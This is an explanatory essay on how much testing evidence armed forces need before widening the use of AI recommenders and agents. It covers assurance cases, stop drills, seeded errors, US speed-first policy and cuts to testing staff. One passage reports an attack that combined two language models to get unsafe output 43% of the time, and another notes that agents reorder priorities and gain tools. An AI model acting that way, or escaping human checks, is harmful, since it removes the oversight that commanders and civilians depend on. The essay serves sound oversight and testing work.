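Results from periods when the staff works without the system help a commander decide whether to stop it. Suppose a faulty recommender still produces 40 tasks an hour, 12 of them wrong, while the staff working by hand would produce 12 tasks, one of them wrong. Stopping the system avoids 11 wrong tasks an hour but gives up 17 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong task does more harm than about 1.5 right tasks do good. If the staff is out of practice and produces only four tasks an hour, one of them wrong, stopping gives up 25 right tasks to avoid the same 11, and the threshold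 rises to about 2.3 right tasks. As manual skill declines, the commander therefore has reason to tolerate worse advice. An armed force that wants the option of stopping the system has to pay for enough trained planners to make stopping a reasonable choice.

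## How much evidence should precede wider use

How much evidence an armed force needs before it uses a recommender more widely depends on how it expands that use. The force can give the system to more users, let it advise on more serious decisions, check its advice less, or use it in more varied conditions. In 2026 the Pentagon expanded its use of Maven in at least two of these ways, by doubling the number of users in eight months and by using it to prioritise targets in a major war.

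Each kind of widening changes one term in a rough estimate of harm:

expected harm per day = recommendations per day × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that staff miss × harm per missed error

Suppose a planning tool makes 100 recommendations a day, 4% are wrong, and staff miss a quarter of the wrong ones. One bad recommendation a day gets through. The army then gives the tool to ten times as many people, who receive 1,000 recommendations a day. It sends some of them into cities, which raises the share of wrong recommendations to 8%. It also cuts review time, and staff now miss half of the errors. As a result, 40 bad recommendations a day get through (1,000 × 0.08 × 0.5), even before anyone uses the tool for more serious decisions.

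Because the terms multiply, an armed force should try to widen use in one way at a time. If results then get worse, it will also know which change to reverse.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links claims about a system to the evidence for them. For a tool that plans river crossings, the claim might be that this version proposes viable plans at least 95% of the time when a battalion has an hour to plan. The evidence might be 59 simulated crossings without a failure. The argument connects the two by showing that the simulated rivers and defenders are enough like real ones and that the software hasn't changed since the test. Test reports often omit this argument, so readers have to supply it themselves.

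Richard and colleagues think the weak link for AI agents is the argument from test results to behaviour in the field. A programme can complete every required test and still have no good reason to expect the agent to behave the same way once deployed. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They then identified what each practice assumes about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken, and for seven they looked for narrower claims that testers might still be able to support.

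| What testers assume | Why agents weaken it | Narrower claims |
|---|---|---|
| They can specify the system's behaviour, its inputs and its connections in advance (three assumptions) | Agents devise new actions, choose their own sources and gain new tools | The agent suits a stated role and context; testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps behind a good-looking answer; software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect |
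| Repeated trials are comparable, results stay valid until a declared change, and the objective stays fixed (three assumptions) | Variation builds up from step to step, memory grows, and agents reorder priorities | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation; they can trace its cause and judge whether it was warranted; corrections reach everything they should in time |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole (one assumption) | Agents pass one another free text that nobody specified | Testers can measure and explain how the whole departs from its parts; they can observe the messages between agents; they can trace failures and how they spread; they can detect behaviour that appears only in the group |
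| A person can understand the system and has the authority and time to stop it (one assumption) | Speed, memory and delegation make the system harder to follow | None assessed |

Models that do well in separate safety tests can still be unsafe when combined. In an experiment cited in the review, an attacker who combined two language models got unsafe output 43% of the time, though attacking either model alone worked less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose the combination to do harm, so the figure doesn't predict how a military system would behave.

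Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such systems behave. It could support the ten narrower claims, but only if the methods for testing them mature.

The review covers only public documents, so secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. The researchers inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and didn't measure them in trials. They chose their dozen interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command.

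They also did not assess human supervision, an important gap because the Pentagon's public assurances about targeting software rest mainly on a person making the decision. They say the promise of oversight currently depends on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator oversees the system. Seeded errors and stop drills could begin to provide that evidence.

### An illustrative ladder

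Richard and colleagues let the authority that fields a system decide how much risk is acceptable. The table below illustrates how such an authority could set its evidence requirements, though no armed force uses it. People check less at each step down the table, so the evidence must be stronger.

| Use | Evidence needed first | Who produces it | What revokes approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafting aid:** staff rewrite everything | Counts of omissions and invented facts in sample drafts; tests with hostile text | Vendor and programme office; a user unit grades a sample | Staff begin to pass on drafts unedited |
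| **Second opinion:** staff plan first, then compare | Blind grading of plans from varied scenarios; a red-team report | Programme office runs the tests; outside officers grade them | A new model, or a grave weakness that staff would not spot |
| **First proposal:** staff start from the tool's plans and check each one | Trials of staff with and without the tool; seeded errors; stop drills | Independent operational testers | An unexplained grave error, or a fall in staff's ability to plan by hand |
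| **Sampled checking:** staff check flagged cases and a random sample | Thousands of scored cases from supervised use; tests of whether the system flags its own doubtful cases | Independent testers; a second team repeats the main results | Errors in the random sample exceed a set limit |
| **Acted on unless stopped:** advice takes effect after a delay | All of the above, plus proof that stops arrive in time and that grave errors are extremely rare | Independent testers who report outside the command that wants the system | One late stop, or any departure from the operating envelope |

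Approval should apply to a task rather than a product, because the same software might qualify for sampled checking when it forecasts fuel use but only as a drafting aid when it proposes strikes. If an army let strike recommendations take effect unless somebody objected, it would in practice be operating an autonomous weapon, which falls under separate rules. Rerouting supply trucks is a more plausible use for the last row.

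Independent testing matters more when staff no longer check every plan, because they are less likely to notice that a test result was too optimistic. A vendor wants to sell the product and a programme manager wants to meet a deadline, which could bias their tests. Those tests are still useful, particularly for finding faults, because both know things about the system that outsiders don't. Independent testers need their own scenarios, a budget that the programme can't cut, and the right to send bad results straight to the person who decides on wider use.

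### One step for a course-of-action tool

Suppose several brigades already use a planning tool for second opinions, and the army wants staff to start from its plans. The claim might read: "With this version of the tool, at least two working sensor feeds and an hour to plan, brigade staffs produce viable plans about as often as they do without the tool, and they stop most of its grave errors."

Testers could recruit 20 brigade staffs and give each one 18 problems, nine with the tool and nine without, assigned at random. Outside officers would grade the 360 plans blind. If the true rate of viable plans is 80% without the tool and 85% with it, a trial of this size has roughly an 80% chance of showing that the tool doesn't lower the rate by more than five percentage points. At two problems a day, the trial would take each staff nine working days.

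The same staffs then review 50 of the tool's plans each. Testers have hidden 50 plans with grave errors among these 1,000. If staff stop 45 of the 50, testers can be 95% confident that staff would catch more than 80% of such plans in the long run. At half an hour per plan, the reviews take each staff about three days. Meanwhile, the software runs through at least 300 new scenarios by itself, and a red team spends four weeks attacking it.

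The work could therefore just about fit into a month, but an army can't easily take 20 staffs away from their duties every time a vendor releases a new model. It might repeat the trials with people only when simulation shows that the new model makes different kinds of error, and limit the tool to "second opinion" use until the results arrive.

If the tool passes the trial, the army should field it in stages, starting with a few units. Suppose each brigade makes two plans a day with the tool, 1% of plans contain a grave error that everyone misses, and the army takes two weeks to learn that the tool caused a plan to fail. If two brigades use it, the first such plan appears after about 25 days on average, and about 0.6 more follow before the army learns the cause. If 50 brigades use it, the first appears after about one day, but 14 more follow. Fielding the tool everywhere at once therefore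 reveals the fault sooner but does far more damage.

A named officer should be responsible for the approval and able to revoke it without asking the programme office. If war breaks out during the trial, a commander may reasonably decide to skip a step. That decision should be explicit and have an end date, and the skipped tests should stay on the schedule.

### The case for speed

The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth lists testing among the "blockers" to remove, and Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

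Their argument begins with the cost of delay. If a recommender would save two soldiers a week, every month of testing costs about nine lives. Armies have made this kind of mistake before. In February 2005, Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon began buying them in large numbers only in 2007, and roadside bombs killed hundreds of American troops in the meantime. (Testing had little to do with that delay.)

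Rivals will not wait either, so an army that spends a year validating a model may go to war with software two generations older than its enemy's. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," says Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Michael also believes the department has historically used too little AI.

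Advocates of speed also expect to learn more from field use than from a test range. Hegseth's strategy calls for putting AI in operators' hands, gathering feedback "within days not years" and updating faster than an enemy can adapt. No test designer can anticipate everything that thousands of users will try. Human planners also make mistakes. The advocates' best evidence for this is the DASH-3 result, although the conditions were unequal.

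Following this reasoning, the strategy directs the Pentagon's AI office to arrange deliveries so that units can receive the latest models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion in choosing vendors. The office must report monthly on the speed of deployment. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its effect on missions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, extended the policy to the intelligence agencies. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a move from governance first to adoption first. But one of NSPM-11's four "pillars" is assurance, which includes testing, and the memorandum gave officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. These methods may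 remain classified, so outsiders may never learn how demanding they are. NSPM-11 also calls for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, it should help testers, because a vendor couldn't silently replace the model they approved. But a vendor that discovered a dangerous fault also couldn't switch the system off on its own, so the government would need its own quick way to do so.

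### The case for evidence first

Kane and Chaudhry accept much of the case for speed, calling the removal of old barriers "long overdue" and agreeing that broad adoption matters more than fielding a system first. But they object that the 30-day target defeats its own purpose, because operators bypass a tool if nobody has established how it fails. They also reported in August that the department had missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, so removing barriers had not guaranteed speed.

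Kane and Chaudhry criticise NSPM-11 for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. This is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum tells the Secretary of War (acting through the head of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence to produce test methods, though it doesn't say who will carry out the tests. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deadline to NSPM-11, but its public text says only "without delay". The 30-day deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy.

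Another objection is that the Pentagon measures usage, which can grow while advice gets worse, particularly if commanders order their staff to use a tool. Mission impact is a better measure, but it takes longer to establish and is hard to attribute to software. A programme manager whose funding depends on both measures will find it easier to raise usage.

Wider use also makes a system harder to withdraw, because staffs come to depend on it. A fault that would have delayed approval by a month may then persist for years.

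### Where the two sides differ

Both sides want fewer deaths and a military that wins, and few on either side would defend fielding a system without tests or waiting for perfect tests. Much of the dispute is about how quickly an armed force would discover and correct a bad decision to field a system.

This can be put in numbers. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new recommender would save two lives a week and a 30% chance that it would cost six. Eight weeks of testing would show which. If the army tests first and fields the tool only if it helps, it saves on average 0.7 × 2 × 44, or about 62 lives in the first year. If it fields the tool at once and withdraws a harmful one after *w* weeks, it saves on average

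0.7 × 2 × 52 − 0.3 × 6 × w = 72.8 − 1.8w

Fielding first is better if the army would discover the harm and act on it within about six weeks. If that took six months, the average falls to about 26 lives. The inputs are invented and real tests are never conclusive, but the calculation shows why people who agree about the technology can disagree about the policy.

How much evidence a tool needs before wider use depends partly on whether its mistakes can be reversed. If a tool drafts a poor supply plan, staff can rewrite it the next morning and the army loses little by learning from experience, but nobody can reverse a strike on a school. This favours adopting drafting and logistics tools quickly and requiring evidence before targeting tools are used more widely. However, both the 30-day target and the demand to remove blockers apply across the department.

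The value of field learning depends on whether anyone collects the lessons. In the Second World War, the US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo went to sea after very little live testing. Crews soon reported that it ran too deep and often failed to explode, but the bureau that designed it blamed the crews. Submariners had to fire torpedoes through a fishing net to prove the depth fault, and the Navy took until late 1943, nearly two years into the war, to fix the last major defect.

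A recommender's errors are harder to notice than a torpedo's failure to explode. To learn from use, an armed force would therefore need to record every recommendation, what staff did with it and what happened next, and have someone outside the programme read the records. But in a review of how federal agencies buy AI, the GAO found that the Department of Defense's policies did not require officials to collect lessons learned.

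The two sides also give different weight to the people who bear the risk. Delay mainly endangers a country's own soldiers, whom their commanders know personally. Errors endanger soldiers too, along with civilians who gain nothing from faster planning and have no say in it. To compare these harms, an official must decide how much each life counts, which test results can't determine. Test reports can at least list expected soldier and civilian deaths separately, so that a decision to accept more of one for fewer of the other is visible.

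Holding commanders accountable doesn't fully solve this. NSPM-11 keeps commanders accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but that passage doesn't mention wrong targets. Even where military law holds a commander responsible for a strike, the commander can't fairly answer for a fault that testers never looked for.

### Testing capacity in the United States

Whichever side is right, the Pentagon has fewer people to do the tests than it had in early 2025. Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) reports that the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team went from 19 posts to five.

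The office also cut its oversight list by about a third, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, there were nearly four programmes per authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about three before the cuts. The cuts streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise. They said troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings, and they worried that the military services could use a faster acquisition route to avoid some operational tests.

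These figures cover all major weapons, and AI recommenders are a small part of that work. A second audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October, examined "Responsible AI", the department's programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that only three of the programme's ten authorised posts were filled that month. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to define the council's role and fix the staffing problem.

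The auditors also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirements matched the Responsible AI principles, and in three they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Learning from use depends on such monitoring to catch any decline after fielding. Ten hand-picked cases can't show how common these gaps are among the 378.

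Independence is also a problem. In August 2025, the department placed its AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth's strategy then had the same under secretary receive the monthly reports on speed and set up the board that can waive testing rules. The official responsible for moving fast also oversees the people meant to slow down an unsafe system. The operational test office sits outside this chain, so the cuts to its staff matter more than the number of posts suggests. The board can't waive requirements set by law, which include operational tests for major programmes before full production.

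Outsiders have also found it harder to learn who is responsible. The AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in the autumn, and in late November its website listed only two leaders. Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm to Vincent who runs Maven. Commanders may well know, but Congress and the public can't easily check whether anyone is responsible for withdrawing the system if it fails.

### British and NATO rules

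Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI in general, including the generative models that the Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 excludes, and cover systems from design to disposal. Each major defence organisation appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. But JSP 936, like the American manual, leaves each project to set its own pass marks, and senior approval adds little if the evidence is weak.

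NATO's approach is more general. Callahan recounts that its revised AI strategy of July 2024 has six principles: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The strategy also aims for a common testing framework, and NATO's innovation programme includes a network of test centres. Member states still decide what to field.

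This is a problem for coalitions, because an army that checks every proposal may receive a target list from an ally that checks one in ten. In a scenario from Richard and colleagues, a national system joins a coalition's planning network and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authority. The approved description of the network is immediately out of date, though no national authority has decided anything. Allies could reduce the problem by attaching to each shared recommendation a short record of the software version, the conditions in which it was tested and the checks people made.

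Britain has also learned how an assurance case can fail. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, a type of assurance case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not done its job properly. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" and keeping them short enough for the people who operate the aircraft to read.
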